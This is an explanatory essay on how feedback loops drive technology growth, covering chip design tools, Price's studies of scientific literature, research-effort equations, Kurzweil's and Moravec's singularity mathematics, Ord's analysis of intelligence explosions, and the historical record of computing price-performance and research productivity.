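# Feedback loops in exponential technology growth: how a growing technology gains resources, and why forecasts miss it

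## What does it mean for a technology to supply its own growth?

Some technologies improve or spread by a fairly steady percentage every year for decades. The number of transistors on a computer chip has grown this way, as has the world's stock of scientific papers. A common explanation is that such a technology supplies part of its own growth, because some of the money, skilled people and better tools it brings go into expanding it further. A circular chain of causes like this is called a feedback loop. It matters for forecasting because anyone who predicts a technology's future has to assume, often without noticing, how much money and labour will go into it.

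Computer chips are a well-documented case. A chip consists of transistors (tiny electronic switches) and the wires between them, and somebody has to work out where each one goes. In the 1970s Intel's engineers did most of this with pencil and paper. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016), a history by Intel engineers, describes how that stopped being possible. The 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors, the 386 of 1985 had 275,000, and the 486 of 1989 had 1.2 million.

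For the 386, the team used TimberWolf, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that places standard blocks of circuitry. It moves the blocks at random and keeps the changes that improve the layout. Early in the run, it also keeps some that worsen it, so that the search does not end too soon at a mediocre result. The more arrangements a computer can try, the better the layout tends to be, and Intel had plenty of time on an IBM 3081 mainframe. In this feedback loop, better chips make computers faster and cheaper, and faster computers do more of the design work. A team of roughly the same size can then design a chip with several times as many transistors, and that chip goes into the next computers. Since the mainframe came from IBM, the loop runs through the computer industry as a whole and not inside Intel.

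Gelsinger and colleagues are clear that Intel needed the computers, because hiring alone could not have kept up. They doubted that Intel could afford, find, train and manage a team much larger than the hundred or so people who eventually designed the 486. They were judging work they took part in, and part of the gain came from better algorithms at Berkeley, which faster computers did not produce by themselves. Still, it is hard to see how a hundred people could have drawn 1.2 million transistors by hand in four years.

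### Doublings, stocks and flows

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price described it in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951) as growth in which the increase at any time is proportional to the amount already there. In symbols, dN/dt = gN, where N is the amount and g the growth rate, and the solution is N = N₀e^(gt). The doubling time is constant at ln 2/g, or about 70/p years for growth of p per cent a year. American spending on research and development, for example, grew by 13 per cent a year in the 1950s and early 1960s, which *Towards a Science of Science* (1966) converts to a doubling every 5.6 years. The number of transistors in Intel's processors rose from 2,300 in 1971 to 3.1 million in 1993, doubling about every 2.1 years.

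A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, such as all the physics papers ever published, and a flow is what a period adds to it, such as this year's papers. Under exponential growth, the two stay in a fixed ratio. Price calculated that, at the current rate of publication, scientists would have needed about sixteen years to produce all the earlier literature in the fields he studied. One of those fields was the theory of determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra. Its literature doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to about 1880, and then the flow stopped growing and the stock rose in a straight line. A forecaster who fixes the flow at its present level is predicting the same kind of straight line, however the stock has grown so far.

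Resources, or inputs, are the people, money, machines and computing power used to improve or expand a technology. For the 486, they were about a hundred designers and the computers they used. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a feedback loop as a case in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and note that most technologies are arguably part of one. Finding a loop is therefore of little use until someone measures how strong it is. For example, a factory with 100 machines might earn enough each year to buy 10 more. If the owners buy them, and profits grow in proportion to the number of machines, capacity grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles in a little over seven years. The growth rate stays at 10 per cent rather than rising. If the owners pay the profit out to themselves instead, the factory stays at 100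 machines.

### Four routes by which growth brings in resources

The most familiar way a technology supplies its own growth is through money. Sales and outside investment pay for more factories, research and marketing, which lead to more sales. The length of each cycle depends on what the money buys. A firm can rent extra computers within weeks, but a new chip factory takes years. Investors can shorten the cycle by paying before the sales arrive, though the loop then depends on their expectations and can stop when they change their minds. It can also stop because everyone who wants the product has bought it, or because competition pushes prices down to cost. In that case customers get the benefit of the improvement and nothing remains to reinvest.

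Success also attracts staff. Price reasoned that if the number of papers is proportional to the number of researchers, exponential growth means that a subject draws in new workers in proportion to its activity, and straight-line growth means that its workforce has stopped growing. He called this interpretation crude. For the bend of 1880, he also considered that his bibliography might have become less complete, though he thought this unlikely. Each turn of this loop takes as long as training people, which is several years for a research scientist and less where people can move over from a neighbouring field. A shortage of recruits or a more exciting neighbouring subject can interrupt the loop, and so can war. The literature on determinants lost the equivalent of about three years between 1940 and 1945.

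The third kind of feedback comes from production. As manufacturers make more of something, they learn to make it more cheaply, and lower prices bring in more buyers. Wright's law is the observation that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. How long each turn of the loop takes therefore depends on how fast the industry grows. Suppose a factory has made 1,000 units so far, makes 1,000 a year, and cuts its unit cost by 20 per cent with each doubling. If its annual output never changes, the next three doublings take one, two and four years, and after those seven years the unit cost is 51 per cent of the original. If lower prices instead bring in enough buyers for annual output to double every year, cumulative production doubles seven times in the same period and the unit cost falls to 21 per cent. The loop stops if buyers do not respond to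 lower prices, or if costs approach a floor that experience cannot lower, such as the price of raw materials.

Finally, the product can be a tool for making its successor, as when engineers use computer chips to design new ones. By 1966, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966*, James Koford and his colleagues at IBM were capturing circuit designs on graphical displays, checking them for errors and automatically converting them into the patterns needed for manufacturing. One turn of this loop takes about as long as a product generation. Albert Yu, who managed Intel's microprocessor division, wanted a new processor every two years, but the 286, 386, 486 and Pentium came out three to four years apart.

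A tool can also fail to fit the job. In the mid-1970s Intel built a logic simulator for the 8086 processor, but the engineers gave up on it because its standard models did not match their unusual circuits and it produced too many irrelevant warnings. In other cases, the tools improve too slowly. Spirakis (1999), in *Designing for Success*, wrote that Intel needed more than 100 software tools to design, validate and test its processors, but that chip complexity was still growing more than twice as fast as the industry's ability to build such devices.

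Google runs a present-day version of this loop. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes an AI system that has laid out parts of every generation of the company's AI chips since 2020, and those chips run its AI models. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in one generation, with wiring 3.2 per cent shorter than human experts achieved, and 25 blocks in the next. Google also designs its chips around its models. Its *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes memory and networking that engineers sized for the needs of current models. These are the company's own accounts. They establish that the loop exists, but a small reduction in wiring in some blocks of a chip does not measure how much sooner the next AI model arrives.

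### Growth that only looks like a loop

Outside resources are inputs whose growth does not depend on the technology's own success. If a parliament has voted to raise a subsidy by 10 per cent a year for a decade, the subsidised industry may well grow by 10 per cent a year without any feedback loop. A resource comes from outside if it would keep growing even if the technology stopped improving. Real cases are often mixed. For example, a parliament may raise a subsidy because last year's results impressed it, which creates a feedback loop through politics.

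The other lookalike is a steady trend whose growing inputs nobody has counted. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. On a graph of output alone, such an industry appears to improve by itself at a constant rate, even though more and more people are working to improve it. To tell whether the technology supplied its own growth, one has to find out both how much the inputs grew and why, because either sales of the product or a government may have paid for those people.

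A technology's output can grow exponentially whether or not the technology supplies its own growth. Suppose three laboratories each double the speed of a computer every two years. The first keeps 100 engineers throughout, and its faster computers make each engineer productive enough to offset the rising difficulty of the work. The second has tools that never improve, so every doubling takes twice as many engineers as the last, and a ministry pays for them. The third also needs twice as many engineers each time, but pays them out of its sales. The three curves of computer speed are identical, so nobody could use them to predict how each laboratory would respond to a change in its resources. If the number of engineers were frozen everywhere, the first laboratory would carry on as before, while in the other two each doubling would take twice as long as the one before it. If instead the ministry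 stopped increasing its grant, only the second laboratory would slow down.

Price's own work contains an example of the problem. In 1951 he attributed the growth of science to the recruitment of workers. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965), he attributed it to the ability of old science to produce new science. He reasoned that the average paper receives about one citation a year and that it takes about 12 citations to make a new paper, so the literature grows by about 8 per cent a year. These figures don't show that old papers drive the growth, because the arithmetic would be the same if something else did. Suppose a government paid for 8 per cent more papers every year, and each new paper cited 12 earlier ones. For every 100 existing papers, the 8 new ones would supply 96 citations, so the average existing paper would still receive about one citation a year.

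### Where the idea comes from

Price was one of the first people to put numbers on self-feeding growth, and he was at least as interested in how it ends. He reported that the literature and manpower of science had doubled every 10 to 15 years for almost three centuries, but that since about 1950 growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen increasingly short of that trend. He expected the shift from free growth to saturation to take three doubling periods, or 30 to 45 years. In their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield also call the levelling-off his main point. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, count his forecast of saturation as a failure because research kept expanding. That is a little unfair to Price, because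 in 1965 he also expected developing countries to keep the world total growing at its usual rate.

The British mathematician I. J. Good applied the idea to machines that think. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) proposed that a good enough machine could start designing a better one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the central passage. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine before 2000. Cunningham and colleagues object to "unquestionably" because the explosion may fail to happen if each improvement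 is harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the general claim that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people devote more resources to advancing it, and that the rate of exponential growth then itself grows exponentially. In the essay's equations, however, spending grows at its own rate, as it would if the resources came from outside the technology. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* repeats the claim and supports it with the price-performance of computing, which by his figures doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years around 1950 and about every year when he wrote. By the argument of the three laboratories, a shortening doubling time does not identify its cause either.

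Kurzweil's statement contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is that feedback loops speed up growth. This could mean only that a technology grows faster with its loop than without it, or it could mean the much stronger claim that its percentage growth rate keeps rising. The second is that planners predict too little growth when they make a fixed-resource forecast, one that assumes resources will stay at or near their present level.

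Kurzweil's favourite evidence that forecasts miss exponential growth is the project to read the human genome. In a talk on the website Edge, he said critics thought the fifteen-year plan ludicrous because the work could take thousands of years at the speed of the first machines, but the speed doubled every year and most of the work came in the last year. His arithmetic is about right, since fifteen years of annual doubling produce 32,767 times the first year's work, just over half of it in the final year. But public and charitable money paid for much of the project, so its success is weak evidence of a feedback loop. And while the critics' forecast assumed a fixed speed, the planners had forecast fifteen years and, by Kurzweil's own account, finished slightly early.

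## When does feedback speed growth up, and when does it only keep growth going?

An equation from the economics of research shows when a feedback loop makes the percentage growth rate keep rising, which is the stronger of the two readings of Kurzweil's claim. It sets the effort going into a technology against the rising difficulty of improving it:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of calculations a computer performs per dollar, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. R is research effort, the combined quantity of researchers, equipment and computing power used to improve the technology. The equation goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones.

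The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and if λ is 0.5, it gives about 1.4 times the progress. Economists usually put λ at 1 or less, because people who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which progress gets harder. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

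g = R^λ / A^β

If λ and β are both 1, a technology that has doubled needs twice the effort to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Returns are diminishing, meaning that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Both exponents are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. One per cent more effort (R) raises the growth rate by about λ per cent, and a one per cent higher level of technology (A) lowers it by about β per cent. Whether growth slows down, stays steady or speeds up therefore depends on how fast R grows compared with A, which in turn depends on where the effort comes from.

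### Three sources of effort

If effort stays fixed and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as the technology improves. The exact solution is A = (A₀^β + βR^λ·t)^(1/β), where A₀ is the starting level. If β is 1, the technology improves linearly with time. If β is 0.5, it eventually improves with the square of time, and if β is 2, with the square root. Progress continues in all three cases, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

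Now suppose that effort grows at a rate of n per year that is set from outside, perhaps by a ministry that raises its grant every year. The growth rate of the technology then settles at λn/β. If the technology grows faster than that, difficulty rises faster than effort can offset it and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 2, effort that grows by 10 per cent a year sustains growth of 5 per cent a year. A single doubling of the grant speeds up progress only until difficulty catches up, after which the technology grows at the old rate from a higher level.

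*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the ratio λ/β the returns to research, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues show that when growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so it can be calculated without measuring λ and β separately. If a technology improves by 30 per cent a year while effort grows by 20 per cent, the ratio is 1.5.

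Finally, suppose that the technology brings in its own effort, and that R is proportional to A^η. The exponent η (eta) is the strength of the loop from technology to effort: a technology that is one per cent better attracts η per cent more effort. Putting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λη−β)

where k is a constant. The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λη−β). If λη is smaller than β, growth slows down in spite of the loop. If the two are equal, the loop exactly offsets the rising difficulty and growth is exponential. If λη is larger than β, the result is self-sustaining acceleration, a growth rate that keeps rising although no outside resource grows.

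If the exponents stay constant, this accelerating growth is hyperbolic, and its formula reaches infinity after 1/(g₀(λη − β)) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. No technology can become infinitely good, so the formula must fail before then.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the same threshold without exponents. In its example, a system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output. It adds 2 units to its 200, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent. If 400 units of input later produce 40 of output, the system adds 4 to 400 and still grows by 1 per cent. It would have to produce 80 to grow by 2 per cent. The loop exists in both cases, but growth accelerates only if output more than doubles each time the inputs double.

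### Four paths from the same starting point

The table gives a worked example in which λ and β are both 1, and a technology starts at a level of 1 and at first rises by 0.4 a year. Effort is fixed in the first row, and the technology brings in effort more strongly with each row after that.

| Research effort | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.40 | 1.80 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
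| Proportional to A^0.75 | 1.46 | 2.07 | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| Proportional to A | 1.49 | 2.23 | 7.4 | 24.5 |
| Proportional to A^1.25 | 1.52 | 2.44 | 16 | 625 |

With effort proportional to A, the technology follows e^(0.4t) and grows at a constant 40 per cent a year, compounded continuously. With effort proportional to A^1.25, it follows 1/(1 − 0.1t)⁴, which reaches infinity at year 10. In the weakest loop, effort is proportional to A^0.75. By year 8 this technology has reached two and a half times the level it would have had with fixed effort, but its growth rate has fallen from 40 to 22 per cent. Because feedback can raise the level of a technology without sustaining its growth rate, the two readings of Kurzweil's claim need separate tests.

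All four technologies start with the same level and the same slope, so they are hard to tell apart from current data. After a year, the exponential path and the one heading for infinity differ by only 2 per cent, which a modest measurement error would hide. A longer history helps if the same feedback loop was already operating. Five years before the start, the growth rate on the path heading for infinity would have been 27 per cent instead of 40. But past growth reflects past resources, and a technology that a ministry funded last decade may now be funded by its own sales.

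In this example, a forecast for year 8 that assumes fixed resources is too low by a factor of nearly six if effort is proportional to A. Someone who extends the exponential curve when effort has stopped growing makes an equally large error, predicting 24.5 when the technology reaches 4.2.

Once the loop passes the threshold, small differences in its strength also matter a great deal. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (2003) solved the equation dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) from a starting value of 1 and found that x reaches infinity at time n. The path in the last row of the table is his solution for n = 4, with time measured in units of two and a half years. Its exponent of 1.25 gives infinity after 10 years, whereas an exponent of 1.01 would take 250. Moravec wrote that he had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce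 infinity. Any constant exponent above 1 does so, though the date may be too remote to matter.

### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's mathematics comes closest to a closed loop in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix that derives his law from a few equations. The two main variables are V, the power of computation per unit of cost, and W, "world knowledge" about how to design and build computers.

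He first assumes that computer power V is proportional to knowledge W, so V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computer power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Better computers add to knowledge and knowledge improves computers, but this loop only keeps growth going at a constant percentage rate.

To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds the resources deployed for computation, N, and sets N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both resources and computer power, so dW/dt = c₂NV. Substituting for N and V gives

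dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W

The growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially, so knowledge grows double exponentially but stays finite at every date. Resources, N, depend only on time in this model, so they come from outside, as in his 2001 essay. The model therefore leaves out the feedback from better technology to more money.

Making resources proportional to knowledge, W, is enough to close the loop. Knowledge then grows at a rate, dW/dt, proportional to W², so its growth is hyperbolic. Suppose knowledge starts at 1 and both knowledge and resources initially grow by 10 per cent a year. In Kurzweil's version with outside resources, knowledge reaches 1.9 after five years and 4.3 after nine. In the closed version, it reaches 2 after five years and 10 after nine, and the formula reaches infinity a year later.

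Kurzweil knew about this result. He shows that if dW/dt = C^W, with C greater than 1, W goes to infinity at time 1/ln C. He then shows that W also reaches infinity in finite time under any equation of the form dW/dt = W^a with a above 1, including what he calls the modest case of W². *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) gets an equation like the first one by assuming that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to e^W and reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil says that innovations usually multiply each other's effects, so he calls his simple proportional equation conservative.

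He rejects infinity because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy appear finite, and because the trends up to then matched a double exponential. The first ground is weaker than it looks, since a double exponential, or even an ordinary one, would also eventually exceed what finite matter and energy allow. The objection shows that the hyperbolic formula must break down at some point, but it could still describe growth well until then. The second ground is weak because the two versions in the example above are only about 5 per cent apart after five years, so a match with one is poor evidence against the other.

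His figures are also hard to reconcile with his own equation. In the version with outside resources, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to those resources, N. Computing's doubling time fell from three years to one over the twentieth century, so the growth rate tripled, and according to the equation resources should have tripled too. But he puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year, so the world would have had to spend some 300 billion dollars a year on computation decades before the first electronic computer. Resources must have grown far more than threefold, and something must have offset most of their effect.

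Rising difficulty may explain why feedback sometimes keeps growth going without speeding it up. Kurzweil's model produces a double exponential only if W appears in the equation to a power of exactly 1. If the power is 0.9, so that progress gets slightly harder, growth settles at a steady rate of ten times c₄. If the power is 1.1, W reaches infinity in a finite time.

Kurzweil also derives the double exponential a second way, this time with a closed loop. He argues that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, so the total value of a network of n users is proportional to n log n. He rejects the better-known estimate of n² by Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, because the internet does not become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. Adding this network effect gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, and he gives the solution as W = exp(e^t). That solution belongs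 to dW/dt = W ln W, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion because the equation as printed also gives a double exponential. A bigger weakness is that he offers no separate evidence that knowledge about computers grows like the value of a network.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) puts Kurzweil's logarithm in a more general setting. Ord asks which equations of the form dA/dt = f(A) reach infinity at a finite date. Each small step up in A takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the speed, f(A), so the total time to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). If that integral is finite, A reaches infinity on a definite date.

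Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. When dA/dt is proportional to A^1.25, each doubling takes 84 per cent as long as the one before. In the worked example, the first doubling takes about 1.6 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years. When dA/dt = A log A, the doubling times also shrink, but roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit. A therefore grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date.

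Ord suggests that such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from each other. Kurzweil makes a similar argument about networks, which Ord says he discovered only afterwards. Ord admits that the range of suitable equations is narrow. Even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth outside that range.

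Delay is a much more robust reason why growth might accelerate without approaching infinity. The differential equations above assume that each improvement immediately starts to help with the next one. But companies have to design and manufacture an improved chip before anyone can use it, and a new AI model needs training. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of trips fit into any period, and each trip adds a finite amount, so the total is finite on every date, however strong the loop is.

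In the worked example, growth is much slower if the technology improves only once a year. Suppose effort is still proportional to A^1.25, but each yearly improvement is 0.4 times A^1.25. The technology then reaches 7.2 at year 5 and 38 at year 8, compared with 16 and 625 when feedback is instantaneous. At year 10, when the continuous formula gives infinity, it reaches 166. Growth still accelerates, from 40 per cent in the first year to 118 per cent in the tenth. A forecaster who used the continuous equation would correctly predict this acceleration but greatly overestimate how fast the technology improves.

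Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord uses a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. These systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the generation time shrinks only in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time is unlimited.

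Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time, the time each trip around the loop takes, can come arbitrarily close to zero, because every kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time. If each trip improves the technology by a constant percentage, growth accelerates while the trips get shorter. Once they reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential, at a faster rate than before. Eventually growth slows and the technology levels off at some ceiling, so the whole path is an S-curve, with almost exponential or faster growth at first. This seems the most believable path for a strong loop. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a few years of rising growth rates how far the technology will go. Even if a technology grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that, and the pattern continued, it would still be finite in every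 future month.

Whether growth in A is accelerating can also depend on the scale used to measure A. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of strength, and on that underlying measure the same programs have improved exponentially. A change of scale can therefore turn steady growth into slowing growth, or make an acceleration disappear, without any change in the programs. Taking the logarithm does not remove a date at which the formula reaches infinity, because the logarithm reaches infinity on the same date. But the choice of scale does matter for weaker claims about acceleration. A quantity such as calculations per dollar is easier to defend than a test score, because twice as many calculations per dollar has a definite meaning.

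### Combining several loops

Most technologies have more than one feedback loop, and loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth can accelerate it together. Cunningham and colleagues give a rule for when only one stock accumulates, here the level of the technology, A. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, then add the products across loops. The sum is the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, and growth accelerates if this elasticity exceeds 1.

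Suppose a technology has λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6. The research equation already contains one loop, from the technology's level directly to its own progress, with a strength of 1 − β, or 0.4. A second loop runs through money. If a 1 per cent improvement raises sales by 1 per cent, which raises the research budget by 0.8 per cent, and each 1 per cent increase in the budget buys 0.6 per cent more research effort, the loop's strength is 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 × λ, or about 0.38. A third loop runs through tools. If a 1 per cent improvement makes research effort 0.4 per cent more effective, the loop's strength is 0.4 × λ, or 0.32.

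The total is 0.78 with only the money loop and 0.72 with only the tools loop, so growth would slow down in either case. With both loops, the total is 1.10 and growth accelerates. Because the links in a loop are multiplied together, a single broken link disables the whole loop. For example, if none of the extra revenue went into research, the money loop's strength would be zero.

The acceleration in this example would be hard to notice. With a total of 1.10, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.10, so a technology that grows by 10 per cent a year now would grow by about 10.7 per cent a year after it had doubled. Growth with a total above 1 is mathematically different in kind from growth with a total of 1, but a ten-year forecast would be nearly the same for 1.10 as for 1.

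Adding loops in this way can give the wrong answer when several stocks accumulate at different speeds. Money may pay for factories or computers that remain in use for years and have loops of their own. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat the general case, in which technological loops between fields of research combine with an economic loop that finances more research. They list, for every pair of stocks, how much one per cent more of one raises the yearly additions to the other. These elasticities form a table, or matrix. Growth accelerates if its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the stocks reinforce each other overall, is above 1.

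An example with two stocks, technology and computers, shows the difference. Suppose that 1 per cent more technology raises further progress by 0.4 per cent and purchases of computers by 1 per cent, and that 1 per cent more computers raises progress by 0.5 per cent. Adding the loops gives 0.4 + (1 × 0.5) = 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. Now suppose that computers also earn money that buys more computers, so that 1 per cent more of them raises purchases by 0.3 per cent. A calculation that followed only the loops through technology would miss this one. Including it raises the largest eigenvalue to about 1.06, so growth accelerates.

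All these calculations use elasticities measured at one point in time, but a loop can weaken as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which a loop improves only one part of a process. If a program has two steps that each take an hour, and feedback makes the first step ever faster but leaves the second unchanged, the program can at most become twice as fast, even though the loop looked strong at the beginning. Likewise, an efficiency that is already at 50 per cent of its maximum can only double once more.

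The return to effort may not stay constant either. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the standard equation allows progress of any speed if R is large enough. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements over several successive rounds. There is a limit to how much effort a field can use at once.

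Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, raise that limit. In Trammell's model, the standard results hold if the limit rises at least as fast as research effort. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology, growth still accelerates, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, a strong loop may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. This is a serious problem for anyone who estimates λ from the past, when effort grew slowly enough for organisations to absorb it. Trammell thinks a shortage of effort was usually the tighter constraint then, so the historical record is weak evidence of what happens when effort grows much faster. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, and measuring the group size at which extra agents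 begin to duplicate each other's work.

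## What kept computing power growing?

We can test these equations on computing's long record, and economists have counted the research effort behind part of it. The best-known trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the doubling time at one year, and in 1975 he revised it to two. Moore's law covers only the chip, but buyers care more about how much calculation a dollar buys, and records of that go back to mechanical calculators.

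### A growth rate that rose for a century

In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) divided the longer record into three periods. He measured price-performance as a machine's operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, divided by the price of the system. It doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after 1985. The annual growth rate rose from about 10 per cent to 35 and then to 100, and price-performance doubled about as many times in the fourteen years to 1999 as in the thirty years before 1985.

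The last step may be partly due to software. Gray attributes the yearly doubling to hardware that improved by 60 per cent a year and software that improved by 40 per cent. At that rate, hardware performance alone would double about every 18 months. The early part of the record is also uncertain, since Kurzweil's figures give a doubling time of three years at the start of the twentieth century and Gray's give seven.

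In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested statistically whether growth had sped up. They used six data series collected by Koh and Magee. Three cover how much data fits into a given volume, how fast a cable carries it and how many calculations a machine performs per second. The other three cover the same abilities per dollar. Five of the six start in the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only record-setting machines, so each series traces the best performance available at the time.

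On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve that includes the straight line as a special case:

y = (1 + s(a + bt))^(1/s)

Here y is performance, t is time, and a, b and s are constants to estimate. The curve solves the equation dy/dt = b·y^(1−s), so growth becomes exponential as s approaches zero, is slower than exponential when s is positive, and is hyperbolic when s is negative. The model also allows for errors that persist from one machine to the next, because treating neighbouring points as independent would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

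In all six series, s was negative and statistically significant, so Nagy and colleagues rejected plain exponential growth each time. The dates at which the fitted curves reached infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful.

Which curve should replace the exponential is much less clear. Nagy and colleagues also tried two exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's double exponential, and compared the fits with a score that penalises extra parameters. The joined exponentials did slightly better than the hyperbolic curve in five series out of six, and the double exponential did slightly worse than it in four, but the differences were too small to show which curve is best. A single break can be explained without a feedback loop. The economist William Nordhaus, using his own data, found a break around the Second World War, which a one-off switch from mechanical to electronic machines could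 have caused. Nagy and colleagues also derive the hyperbolic curve without a loop, by assuming that an innovation is complete only when the last of its many separate requirements is met.

Since then, progress has not followed the accelerating curves. Engineers raised the clock speed of processors from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, but soon had to stop at a few gigahertz because faster chips ran too hot. They put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only with work that programmers can divide. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, adding processors can never make the program more than ten times as fast. In 2020 the blog Nintil found that transistor counts were still rising exponentially while other measures had slowed. On one speed test, Intel's processors had improved only 1.5-fold since 2016, although AMD's, which started well behind, had improved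 sixfold.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, also say that progress in computers is slowing. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) cautiously predicts another 20 years of high growth at a gradually falling rate. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, calculations per dollar currently grow by 27.5 per cent a year, doubling every two and a half to three years. Gray's figure is for a different kind of hardware, so the comparison is rough. But if the doubling time had kept shrinking after 1999, it would now be well under a year.

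### How many researchers did it take?

Even steady doublings took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers from spending, using a method described in their 2017 working paper. They added up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the firms could have hired if they had spent all the money on salaries, including what went on laboratory equipment. Dividing by income keeps rising wages from being counted as increased research effort.

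Firms such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and colleagues counted only part of each conglomerate's research spending, based on the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. In a stricter version that also adjusted the spending of specialised chip firms this way, research effort rose only 8-fold between 1971 and 2014, compared with 26-fold in a broader version. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, but that mostly reflects the success of one firm, which was very young in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending.

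Bloom and colleagues assumed that density grew at a constant, continuously compounded rate of 35 per cent a year, which equals 41 per cent from one year to the next, or a doubling every two years. If growth stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, research productivity, meaning growth per unit of effort, fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year. If growth slowed towards the end, research productivity fell even further.

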